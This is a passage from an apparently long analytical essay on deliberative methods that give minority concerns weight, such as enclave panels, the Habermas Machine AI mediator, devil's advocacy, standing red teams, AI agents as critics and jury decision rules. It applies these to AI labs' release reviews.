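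Karpowitz and colleagues tried this in October 2006, when more than 40 Silicon Valley cities were planning a wireless broadband network. They followed the format of a Danish consensus conference, in which a small panel of residents studies a subject, questions experts in public and agrees on recommendations. But they recruited only from groups that seldom had broadband at home, such as low-income, disabled and elderly people. About 80 social service agencies and community organisations distributed application forms, and the organisers chose 12 panellists from 95 applicants. The panel met over three weekends and questioned 11 experts from industry, government and community groups.

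The share of panellists who could explain the difference between broadband and dial-up rose from two-thirds to over 90 per cent, a gain of 25 percentage points, compared with 7 in a control group of 15. The panellists also avoided groupthink. At first many could not name any point on which they disagreed, but by the last weekend all 12 could. They argued for a long time about whether poor households should get free access. Some feared that people would not value a free service or that it would be worse, while a committed minority considered it essential. They eventually recommended a "free or discounted tier" with the same speed, privacy and security as the full-price service. They also raised users' privacy and the public's role in running the network, which the organisers' briefing had left out.

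Those two additions are the most interesting result for minority concerns. A panel of typical residents might have raised them too, but the organisers ran no mixed panel for comparison. The conference had 12 panellists and was evaluated by the researchers who ran it, so the case shows that a separate meeting can work, but not that it works better than a mixed one. *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity* (Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael, 2016) later described several ways to combine separate meetings with discussions among a wider public and with government.

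The main risk is group polarisation. In *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2019) writes that members of deliberating groups typically end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. In a like-minded group, most of the arguments favour the same side, and people who want the others' approval match the group's view or go beyond it. Members who dislike the direction may leave, and the rest then move further. Sunstein concedes, however, that low-status people often stay quiet in mixed groups, so separate meetings add to the arguments a society hears. An extreme view may also be right, as support for abolishing slavery was in the early 1800s. A shift should therefore be judged by whether members moved because of the arguments or because they wanted to fit in.

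The Finnish experiment of 2012 tested the risk directly. The researchers randomly assigned opponents and supporters of immigration to like-minded or mixed groups. Every group had a moderator, balanced information and rules about respect and giving reasons. Opinions were measured on a scale from 0 to 14, with higher scores more favourable to immigration. In mixed groups, opponents moved from 4.3 to 6.1. Opponents in like-minded groups also became more favourable, by 0.67 points, although Sunstein would expect them to harden. Three weeks later they were 1.1 points above where they had started. Supporters in like-minded groups polarised only slightly. Correct answers to factual questions rose from 43 to 63 per cent, with similar gains in every type of group.

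The result is less impressive than it looks. Opponents in the control group, who only filled in questionnaires, also moved by 0.49 points, so the separate discussion may have had little immediate effect. Some participants may have given the answers they thought respectable. The participants were also strangers who did not know that the researchers had grouped them by opinion, whereas patients or activists would know what they had in common. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) analysed a Finnish experiment on immigration and found no social, cognitive or emotional differences between people who became more extreme and people who became more moderate. An organiser therefore cannot prevent polarisation by screening participants.

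Rules seem to help more. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019), in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, tested whether deliberative norms make a difference in like-minded groups. Their work supports the view that a moderator and discussion rules can stop opinions from becoming more extreme. Without that structure, talking only to like-minded people can polarise them. In an experiment by Sara Hobolt, Katharina Lawall and James Tilley, described in Political Science Now's *Echo Chambers Polarize*, strangers talked about politics on Zoom for 30 minutes. Those who talked only to supporters of their own side became more polarised than those who also heard the other side. A lab that arranges a separate meeting should therefore give its members the opposing arguments beforehand, appoint a moderator, ask for a list of concerns to take to the full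 session, and leave the final position open until then.

### The Habermas Machine

An organiser can go further and keep all the participants apart, with a mediator talking to each of them privately. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of a Google DeepMind AI system as the mediator. The system is called the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that rational people would reach agreement under ideal conditions of discussion.

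About five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts candidate statements, perhaps 32, that might express what the group has in common. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to pick the best. The participants rank the leading drafts themselves, and each writes a private critique of the winner. The system then revises the winning statement using the opinions and critiques. The participants vote again, then choose between the first winner and the revised one. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

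The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, most of them recruited online. In one test, participants in 75 groups preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. The mediator was a fellow participant who had some training and was promised a bonus. The human mediators could not revise their statements after critiques, but the system's margin also came from its first drafts. In other tests, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, but did not rise in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. The researchers also recruited a representative sample of 200 people for a virtual citizens' assembly of three one-hour sessions, without the usual phase of expert evidence. Support for reducing the prison population rose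 from 60 to 75 per cent in the assembly, while opinions on Brexit did not change.

To see whether the system ignored minorities, the researchers used another language model to place every opinion and statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". They modelled each group statement's position as w × (average minority opinion) + (1 − w) × (average majority opinion). The minority made up 29 per cent of the group on average, and its weight w in the first statements was also 0.29. In the revised statements it rose to 0.36, about a quarter more than the minority's share. Apparently the first statements appealed to the majority, the minority objected, and the revised statements moved towards the minority's opinion.

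This is the most promising finding for minority concerns, but a statement can move towards the minority on this measure and still leave out the particular fact that worried them. Outside raters saw no difference between the system and the human mediators in whether the statements included the minority view. Participants' own opinions also moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. In a group of five, a minority of 29 per cent is one or two people, so the result is little evidence about a view held by one person in fifty.

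The voting rule does not itself protect minorities. Under the Schulze method, which the system can use, a statement always wins if a majority prefers it to every alternative, so three of five members can carry a statement by ranking it first. The extra weight therefore probably comes from the critiques, which change the drafts on offer. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), points out that designers could choose a different rule to give minorities more weight. An earlier version of the system tried a rule that considered only the most dissatisfied member. The paper also warns that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would distort the result before any vote.

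The same follow-up proposes a way to include 1,000 people. The system would find common ground at 100 virtual tables of ten, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statement at every level, which would make the process easier to check. However, a concern raised at only one table would have to survive three rounds of drafting. If it had a 50% chance of surviving each round, it would have a one-in-eight chance of reaching the final text.

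Much of the later criticism concerns the aim of agreement itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several critics, among them Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory. The review concludes that it is not enough for participants to endorse the result; they must also be able to trace and contest how the system represents them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system does nothing to inform participants, so a group that starts with a false belief may end up agreeing on it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) summarises a German study of 1,850 people, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A lab that used such a tool to consult people about AI could therefore lose the critics it needs to hear. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses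 people's lack of time by letting AI representatives deliberate on their behalf, which makes it even more important that each person can check what their representative said.

Ordinary summaries by language models are more concerning than the Habermas Machine. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had several models summarise them. An automated judge, trained on 4,500 human assessments of the summaries, then scored 18 models. The summaries systematically under-represented minority views, and the order of the opinions also affected the result. The judge's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), and newer models may do better. Still, a lab that summarises thousands of comments with its own model should expect some views to be under-represented. It can send the draft to every contributor,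 ask whether their concern is in it, and attach any missing concerns in the contributors' own words.

### How a sponsor can waste the result

The body that commissions a mini-public can make it tokenistic even if the lottery, briefing and discussion are all fair, most easily through its choice of question. For example, a lab could ask its users how a chatbot should remind them to take a break, when some of them are concerned that it encourages long conversations in the first place. The panel could then run fairly and still never discuss that concern. The Silicon Valley panel had some protection against this because its members could add their own subjects.

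Timing can have the same effect. When that panel met, the planners had already decided that private companies would own and manage the network, although prices and help for poorer residents were still open. Likewise, a lab that consults people after training a model may be able to change only a warning label. But real influence can take a long time. Tessler and colleagues describe how American officials rewrote the formula for allocating donated kidneys after patients and doctors objected that the old one might be unfair to the elderly. Patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years. For a model specification, a standing panel that meets before each major revision would be more realistic than a new assembly for each dispute.

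A sponsor can also ignore the recommendations. Making them binding would create other problems, since a panel chosen by lot is not accountable to anyone and interest groups would have more reason to try to pack it. Karpowitz and colleagues suspect that a one-time advisory role may suit disadvantaged groups best, because it gives them enough at stake to do the work without a permanent relationship with officials, which could lead to co-optation. Because advice is easy to ignore, the sponsor should publish before the first session which choices are still open, when it will make them and who will respond to the panel.

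In 2023 Meta commissioned a deliberative poll on generative AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, with participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The organisers published the results, but Meta was not bound by them, and outsiders can't easily tell which product decisions the poll changed. OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked the public how their models should behave.

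Some campaigners want the forums to be run independently of the companies. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign active in 2026, calls for community assemblies and global citizen deliberation in the international governance of AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) argues for a worldwide citizens' assembly, independent of both the labs and national governments, to help decide how fast the technology advances. Independence would stop a lab from choosing a convenient question or a friendly panel, but it would not give the assembly access to the lab's unpublished test results or require the people who approve a release to read the assembly's report.

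## Assigned critics, red teams and real dissenters

Unlike an outside assembly, a lab's own staff can see unpublished test results, and the lab can ask some of them to argue against a decision before making it. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a proposal regardless of their own view, while an authentic dissenter actually disagrees with it. Devil's advocates are easier to arrange, since a manager can appoint one for any meeting, but authentic dissenters did better in most experiments comparing the two.

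### Four ways to arrange criticism

The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, which for centuries appointed an official to argue against making a candidate a saint. Management researchers test a more elaborate version. Half of the group writes down a recommendation, with the assumptions and facts behind it, and hands it to the other half. The critics look for everything wrong with it and explain why the group should not adopt it. The first half then revises the recommendation, and the exchange continues until both halves can accept the result.

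In dialectical inquiry, the critics must also produce a specific plan of their own, which Richard Cosier considers the fundamental difference from devil's advocacy. They replace the first plan's assumptions with plausible opposites and build a rival recommendation on them. The two sides debate until they agree which assumptions hold, then write a joint recommendation. The method suits disputes about a model specification. On questions about suicide, for example, one draft might assume that most people who ask are in danger, and the other that most are students, carers or novelists. By debating these assumptions, the staff would at least learn what they need to find out.

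The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in the Harvard Business Review in 2007. The leader explains a plan and asks the team to imagine that it has already failed badly. Members list the reasons in silence, read them out in turn, as in the nominal group technique, and look for ways to strengthen the plan. Because everybody has to criticise the plan, nobody looks disloyal for doing so. The evidence is modest. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people give more reasons for an event when they are told that it has definitely happened, but the reasons are not necessarily better. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than listing pros and cons did, which is an improvement only if they were overconfident before.

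A decision red team is assigned to challenge a plan or conclusion. It works separately from the planners but needs access to the same evidence. The team lists the assumptions the conclusion depends on and checks the support for each. It then works out how an opponent might respond, or what else could explain the evidence, and reports to someone who can change the plan.

AI labs usually use "red-teaming" to mean attacking a model to find faults, for instance by coaxing it into explaining how to make a weapon. The findings are part of the evidence for a release review. A decision red team would instead ask whether the reviewers have drawn the right conclusion from that evidence. A lab with hundreds of model red-teamers could still have nobody to ask why good A/B results should outweigh the testers' unease, as someone should have asked in April 2025.

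### Structured conflict against consensus

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, had groups of business students work on a company's strategy. Some groups used devil's advocacy, some used dialectical inquiry, and the rest discussed the case freely until they reached consensus. Both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry led to better recommendations and assumptions than free discussion, and dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the decision and work together again.

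Two of the researchers later studied where the advantage came from by comparing each group's work with that of its own members (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*). Groups that used structured conflict produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member did. This suggests that the procedures helped groups draw on abilities that go unused in free discussion.

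Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert recommendation that nobody was assigned to criticise. The results for dialectical inquiry were less consistent, and neither method was clearly better. Later experiments have not settled which is better. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments with a business simulation in which students and experienced managers planned better for the long term with dialectical inquiry and were more satisfied with it than with devil's advocacy or consensus.

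A lab can therefore choose between the two on practical grounds. Devil's advocacy needs only one proposal, so it is quicker to set up before a release. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from disagreement, because the structured groups also had to write down their assumptions and go through them in order, which might have helped even without a critic. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, says that research on devil's advocates has found mixed results that depend heavily on context, and that less of it comes from real organisations.

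### Critics who mean it

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a real dissenting minority with three kinds of devil's advocate, to separate the effect of arguing a position from the effect of believing it. In one version, the group knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, in another it knew that the advocate disagreed, and in the third it did not know what the advocate thought. The authentic minority did better than all three advocates, as measured by the number and quality of the solutions that people came up with.

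The most surprising of these results is that an advocate who believed in the assigned position still stimulated less thought than an authentic dissenter, even though the two differed mainly in that the advocate had been given the role. This suggests that if an engineer has doubts about a release, a manager who makes that engineer the official devil's advocate could weaken the objection.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) tested whether groups look mainly for information that supports the option they favour. They asked 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations individually which option they preferred, then formed groups of three. In some groups everyone preferred the same option, while others had a majority and a minority. Half of the conditions also included a devil's advocate. Real disagreement was more effective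 than devil's advocacy at preventing a one-sided search, partly because it made members less confident. This result is useful for release reviews, where the group often decides which further tests to run.

Neither experiment shows whether real dissent leads to the right decision. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. They gave 135 groups of three students a task with a correct answer, choosing one of four pilots for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. In most groups, however, the researchers divided the information so that the best candidate looked worse than the others to each member. Members studied their own sheets and wrote down a preference, and the researchers formed groups with different patterns of agreement.

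| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 100% |
| All three favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all of them were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one of them was right | 42 | 62% |

Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong, just as a mistaken dissenter had helped Asch's subjects. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts, while unanimous groups talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54 per cent. Groups that disagreed also spent less of the discussion repeating facts that everyone already knew or that supported their own favourites. One unanimous group chose its pilot without mentioning any facts. Groups with a lone dissenter succeeded about as often as groups split three ways (44 and 43 per cent).

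The difference between unanimous groups and groups in which everyone was wrong is statistically borderline (p = .044). The evidence that having one member who was right helped is much stronger. That member had no more information than the others and could not prove the case alone, so the group had to put the proof together in discussion, and 38 per cent of these groups still failed. The conditions were also more favourable than in most workplaces, because the students knew that a correct answer existed, had to decide unanimously and risked nothing by disagreeing. In 1985, Stasser and Titus found no such benefit from disagreement, but their attempt to create it seems to have produced the intended split in at most 15 of 57 groups.

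A lab should look for disagreement when it chooses reviewers. If one in five suitable people has doubts about a release, a randomly chosen panel of three has a 51 per cent chance of including no doubters. The organiser can collect private opinions first, as in the written procedures described earlier, and make sure that at least one doubter is on the panel. Variety of background is not a reliable substitute. Nemeth makes this point about American presidential cabinets, whose members may differ in sex and ethnicity but are chosen for their loyalty and similar politics.

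### Why a role-player changes fewer minds

Part of the explanation is that a colleague's disagreement is itself evidence. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a serious fault. A careful colleague would object 60 per cent of the time if the fault existed and 15 per cent of the time if it did not. The objection is four times as likely if the fault exists, so the reviewer should raise the estimate from 20 to 50 per cent even before considering the colleague's reasons. A devil's advocate would object in either case, so the objection alone should leave the estimate at 20 per cent, and only the arguments can change it.

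But this does not explain why the advocate who was known to hold the assigned view also did worse. Nemeth argues that people respond to being challenged by someone who believes something different. In Schlitz's interview with her, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she says "you can't argue with the person who's pretending". A believer can answer follow-up questions, concede a weak point and persist with a strong one, while a role-player has to invent answers, and listeners may treat the exchange as a performance.

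An assigned critic can strengthen the group's original opinion. In an earlier experiment by Nemeth and colleagues, people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for the position they already held. A team that has answered a series of weak objections may believe it has tested its plan. An assigned critic also has only the facts the organiser supplies, whereas a real dissenter may disagree because of something nobody else has seen.

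### When an assigned role still helps

Assigned criticism can be useful if some members already disagree. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey (2008) had groups of three make a series of decisions about how to divide money between two alternatives. Groups were less inclined to put more money into a losing alternative when their members had started with different preferences and one of them also played devil's advocate. The role may make it easier for people to voice a disagreement they would otherwise drop.

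A devil's advocate can also help a group find facts that its members hold separately. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found in *Uncovering hidden profiles* that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions on such a task than groups in free discussion. But the groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, which could make it harder to carry out the decision. The researchers recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism, and warn that the benefit may be smaller when the crucial facts are better hidden.

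If everyone really agrees, there is no authentic dissenter to invite, and a serious written critique is probably the best substitute. Nemeth describes how the investment firm Finchwood Capital has someone spend several days writing a memo against a purchase it has already decided to make, and then defend the memo under questioning. She calls this "about as close as you could get" to a real dissenter. Her evidence is one firm's practice, but the idea is sensible. A critic who has several days can look for new facts, which someone appointed at the start of a meeting can't do. A lab could commission such a memo as soon as it has a candidate model, when the results might still change the plan.

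### Standing red teams

Some governments have permanent units for this work. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise in October 1973, and the surprise succeeded largely because Israeli military intelligence was convinced that they would not attack. The service afterwards set up a small department to argue against its own assessments. The department is often called *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that roughly means "the opposite is more likely".

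Yosef Kuperwasser, who had led the service's research division, described the arrangement in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Experienced officers criticise the division's papers and write their own with opposing conclusions. They also examine drastic changes that the defence establishment considers unlikely. Their memos go straight to the director of military intelligence and the main decision-makers, so the analysts they criticise cannot block them. Kuperwasser also stresses that the analysts respect these officers. This is an insider's favourable account, but a lab could copy both protections by giving its critics direct access to leaders and choosing critics whose judgement colleagues respect.

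These protections did not keep Israel from being surprised on 7 October 2023. According to Israeli press reports, the head of the department had warned in the preceding weeks that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. A direct line ensures that a warning arrives, but the recipient can still dismiss it. The New York Times reported that a real dissenter, an intelligence analyst, had warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely matched an attack plan Israel had obtained, and that a colonel dismissed the scenario as "totally imaginative".

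In the days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, George Tenet, then director of the CIA, set up the Red Cell, a small group of analysts who were to think unconventionally and send their ideas to senior officials. Micah Zenko describes the unit in *Red Team* (2015). Its papers carried a notice that they were meant to provoke thought and offer an alternative viewpoint. The notice let analysts speculate without committing the agency, but it also gave readers an excuse to ignore the papers. Having such a unit did not guarantee that the most important judgements would be challenged. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that, before the invasion of Iraq, the American intelligence agencies had not used red teams or devil's advocacy to test their belief that Iraq had active weapons programmes.

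Criticism can also become a polite ritual. James Thomson, who worked on Asian policy under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, gave an example in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). George Ball, a senior State Department official, sincerely opposed the escalation of the war. His colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and periodically asked him to speak. In Thomson's account, this let Ball feel that he had done his duty and let the others feel that they had heard the other side, while the escalation continued. This fits Nemeth's finding about advocates who believe what they are told to argue.

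All of this is weak evidence, because the units' work is mostly secret, the accounts come from former officials, and researchers choose cases because of a famous failure. A unit that opposes every assessment will also have been right before every disaster, so judging its value requires knowing how often it raised false alarms and how often it changed a decision for the better. An AI lab can keep that record more easily than an intelligence service, because it makes many release decisions and soon learns something about how each model behaves. The red team should write down its predictions, and someone else should check them later. It should also be able to choose its own subjects and see the same transcripts as the product team, since otherwise it can criticise only what that team has decided to show it.

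### An AI system as the critic

An AI system has no career to risk when it writes objections. Labs already use models to examine their work, as when Anthropic had Claude review a risk assessment. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, proposed a system that would also pass on a junior member's objections as its own. They expected this to make junior members feel safer, but a later experiment found that it made them feel less safe.

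In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) divided 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chatted online for 20 minutes to choose a team leader or a contractor. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bold one. Seniors could also decide whether the junior received a bonus, although everyone was paid the same in the end.

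Each group completed one task without AI and one with it. In half the groups, a system based on GPT-4o joined in after every eight messages, usually with a question that challenged the emerging agreement. In the other half, the junior could also send private messages to the system, which paraphrased them and posted them as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel. The system also posted its own objections, so that nobody could tell which came from the junior. The juniors' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the amount they wrote were as follows.

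| Juniors | No AI | AI objections | AI objections and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The AI's own objections improved the juniors' experience and made them feel less marginalised, but did not make them feel safer. One participant no longer felt like the only person who stood out, and another said the atmosphere became more fluid. With the relay, the juniors' psychological safety fell by an estimated 1.40 points compared with no AI, after adjustment for differences between participants, and their sense of influence fell by 1.24 points. The seniors' ratings barely changed.

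The paper reports that the relay increased participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors wrote more text but did not send significantly more messages, and the difference in text was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Across all conditions, about 80 per cent of the final decisions matched what the seniors wanted.

Interviews help to explain why the relay backfired. Seniors found the AI easy to disregard, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors lost nothing when seniors ignored an objection the AI had generated, but when the objection was relayed, the junior behind it watched the group dismiss a personal opinion and could not defend it without revealing whose it was. Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn, by which time the discussion might have moved on, and some disliked how it rephrased what they had written.

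Only 12 juniors used each version, so the exact figures are uncertain. A more serious limitation is that the juniors' opinions came from their instructions, so the experiment compares ways of supporting assigned dissent. An engineer with a real worry about a model might care more about being ignored, or might fear management enough to prefer the relay anyway. Lee and colleagues accept that a hidden channel could still be worthwhile where open dissent is severely punished. They suggest letting senders edit and approve the wording, and requiring groups to respond briefly to each objection before they vote. The second suggestion addresses the problem more directly, because the objections reached the group but nobody had to answer them.

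For now, a lab has better grounds for using AI to produce extra objections than for using it to speak for staff. The lab should label those objections as the AI's own, because colleagues who suspect that some secretly come from a junior engineer may try to guess which ones.

### When AI agents disagree with one another

A lab might also have several AI agents review a model together. These agents have no careers to protect, but they can still conform. In a version of Asch's experiment, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, gave language models reasoning problems along with the answers of other supposed agents. The models tended to follow wrong majorities, and the size of the majority affected this tendency. Prompting a model to reconsider its answer, or giving it a more independent persona, reduced conformity.

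Discussion among agents can lead them to abandon a correct minority answer. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), Wynn, Satija and Hadfield had models of different abilities debate questions and found that accuracy sometimes fell as the debate went on. Agents often gave up a correct answer after reading another agent's faulty reasoning. However, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) found that debate improved models' arithmetic and factual accuracy, and described cases in which the group reached the right answer even though every agent had started with a wrong one.

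Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tried to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of having several answers. Across seven benchmarks, a majority vote on the agents' first answers accounted for most of the improvement that others had credited to debate. In their mathematical model of debate, agents adjust their beliefs in proportion to the answers they see. Individual agents change their minds, but the expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from one round to the next.

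Suppose one of five agents is right, and the agents copy one another at random until they all agree. They settle on the correct answer one time in five, which matches its initial share, whereas a majority vote would always reject it. If four of the five are right, random copying loses the correct answer one time in five, while a vote always keeps it. Neither procedure gives the lone agent's answer more weight if that agent has better evidence.

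Adding agents may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Five agents built on the same model are presumably even more alike, so a four-to-one majority may be little stronger as evidence than one agent's opinion.

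These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may be better at recognising a sound argument. Until a lab has tested its own agents, it should save each agent's first answer before the agents see one another's, and send any minority answer and its evidence to a person or a separate checker. For example, if one agent in five reports that a model encouraged a delusion, someone can check the transcript.

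## Decision rules that give a minority weight

Once someone has checked an objector's evidence, the group still has to decide whether to act on it. A decision rule defines what a group needs to make a decision, such as a majority, unanimity or the absence of unanswered objections. It determines how many people it takes to force or block a decision. It can also change the discussion beforehand, because members who already have enough votes have little reason to persuade anyone else.

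### Majority, supermajority, unanimity and consent

If releasing a model requires votes from q of n reviewers, any n − q + 1 of them can block the release.

| Rule | Needed to release | Needed to stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 5 votes | 5 people |
| Two-thirds | 6 votes | 4 people |
| Unanimity | 9 votes | 1 person |
| Consent | No reasoned objection | 1 person with a reasoned objection |

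Under majority rule on a nine-member panel, four objectors can argue against a decision but cannot block it, and the other five can end the discussion whenever they like. A manager who expects a close vote can also try to swing it by appointing a friendly reviewer. A two-thirds rule makes this harder and gives four objectors a veto, but a lone specialist still cannot block a decision. Four members can also abuse their veto, for example by holding up a release until their own team gets more staff.

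A unanimity rule gives every member a veto. In eighteenth-century Poland, any member of parliament could void a whole session's laws, and neighbouring countries bribed members to do it. Honest mistakes can also block a decision. If each of nine reviewers independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model, at least one will object 37 per cent of the time. A product team that keeps running into false alarms will look for ways around the review.

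Under consent, a proposal passes unless someone gives a reasoned objection that it would do harm, even if some members dislike it. Organisations that practise sociocracy, a Dutch system of self-management, decide this way. Somebody has to judge whether an objection is reasoned. A chair with that power can dismiss inconvenient objections, but if objectors judge their own, the rule is hardly different from unanimity. The testers who felt in April 2025 that GPT-4o was slightly off might have failed a strict standard, since they had no measurements. A lab could instead accept an example conversation and an explanation of the possible harm. The facilitator should also ask each member in turn, because treating silence as consent does not protect people who are afraid to speak.

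Supermajority, unanimity and consent rules all favour whatever happens if the group fails to agree. Before a release, the model usually stays in the lab unless the group agrees to release it, so these rules help people who think it is dangerous. When a group is revising a model specification, the old text usually stays in force until they agree on a change. If that text harms a small group of users, a unanimity rule lets one person who supports it block a change. Similarly, if a lab required unanimity to withdraw a model after launch, one person could keep it in use. Before choosing a threshold, a lab should therefore decide what happens if the group can't agree. It can also make pausing a release easier than approving one.

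### Pressure on the last holdout

Much of the evidence on unanimity comes from American juries. Most US criminal trials already required a unanimous verdict when the Supreme Court outlawed the exceptions in 2020, as Davenport and Winet (2022) note in *Pivotal voting*.

People who can block a decision often give way. The Chicago Jury Project, which began interviewing former jurors in the 1950s, reconstructed the first ballot in 225 trials. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), a review of 206 studies, reports that the majority on that ballot got its verdict more than 90 per cent of the time. Most jurors may have started on the side with the better evidence, so this does not prove that majorities bullied anyone. But some jurors agree only outwardly. In *A Jury of One*, a study of felony trials, more than a third of jurors said they would have decided against their jury's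 verdict if it had been entirely up to them.

Sundby's *War and Peace in the Jury Room* uses jurors' accounts of death-penalty cases to examine how majorities persuade holdouts. Davenport and Winet study another source of pressure, the possibility that the group will fail to decide, which may lead people to vote against their own conclusions. A reviewer who is the only obstacle to a launch faces the same pressure. A lab that requires unanimity should therefore accept "no agreement" as a legitimate result and plan what follows, such as another week of tests. A secret final ballot would also help, although on a small panel the others may still guess who objected.

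The burden of proof seems to matter too. Mock-jury research suggests that a minority arguing for acquittal can persuade the others more easily than a minority arguing for conviction, as *A Jury of One* also notes. A likely reason is that the prosecution has to prove its case. If so, a lab could help objectors by requiring those who want a release to show that the model is safe enough.

### What unanimity does to a discussion

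In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington describe the best-known experiment on jury voting rules. They showed 69 twelve-person mock juries a filmed re-enactment of a murder trial and required at least 12, 10 or 8 votes for a verdict. *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012) reports that jurors shifted their views during discussion more under unanimity than under majority rule.

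The timing of the vote may be part of the reason. Some juries vote first and then argue about verdicts, while others work through the evidence and vote at the end. Research summarised by the law firm Proskauer suggests that up to half of juries vote first. Juries that do not need unanimity are more likely to vote first, and tend to stop deliberating once they have enough votes. A lab can avoid this under any decision rule by postponing the vote until the group has discussed the evidence for each recorded concern.

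Whether unanimity changes the outcome is much less clear. In one experiment that Devine and colleagues summarise, unanimous juries showed more emotion and disagreement, shared more information and more often failed to reach a verdict. Other experiments found that the decision rule had no effect on verdicts. A separate article, also called *Jury Decision Making*, points out that researchers can rarely know which verdict was right. So there is some evidence that unanimity leads to fuller discussion, but little that it leads to better decisions.

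### Who speaks and who is heard

Christopher Karpowitz, who also worked on the Silicon Valley panel, and his colleagues tested how the decision rule affects women and men. They divided 470 people into 94 groups of five, with zero to five women in each. Each group had to choose a fair way to share the money its members would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned each group to decide by majority or unanimity, and members voted by secret ballot. Discussions lasted 25 minutes on average, and the researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track to measure how long they spoke. If everyone participated equally, each person would speak for 20 per cent of the time.

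| Women in the group | Majority: average woman | Majority: average man | Unanimity: average woman | Unanimity: average man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

A lone woman spoke much more under unanimity than under majority rule, and the remaining gap between her and the men was not statistically significant. But unanimity also helped a lone man, who went from speaking slightly less than an equal share to speaking far more. Women in groups with only one man therefore did better under majority rule.

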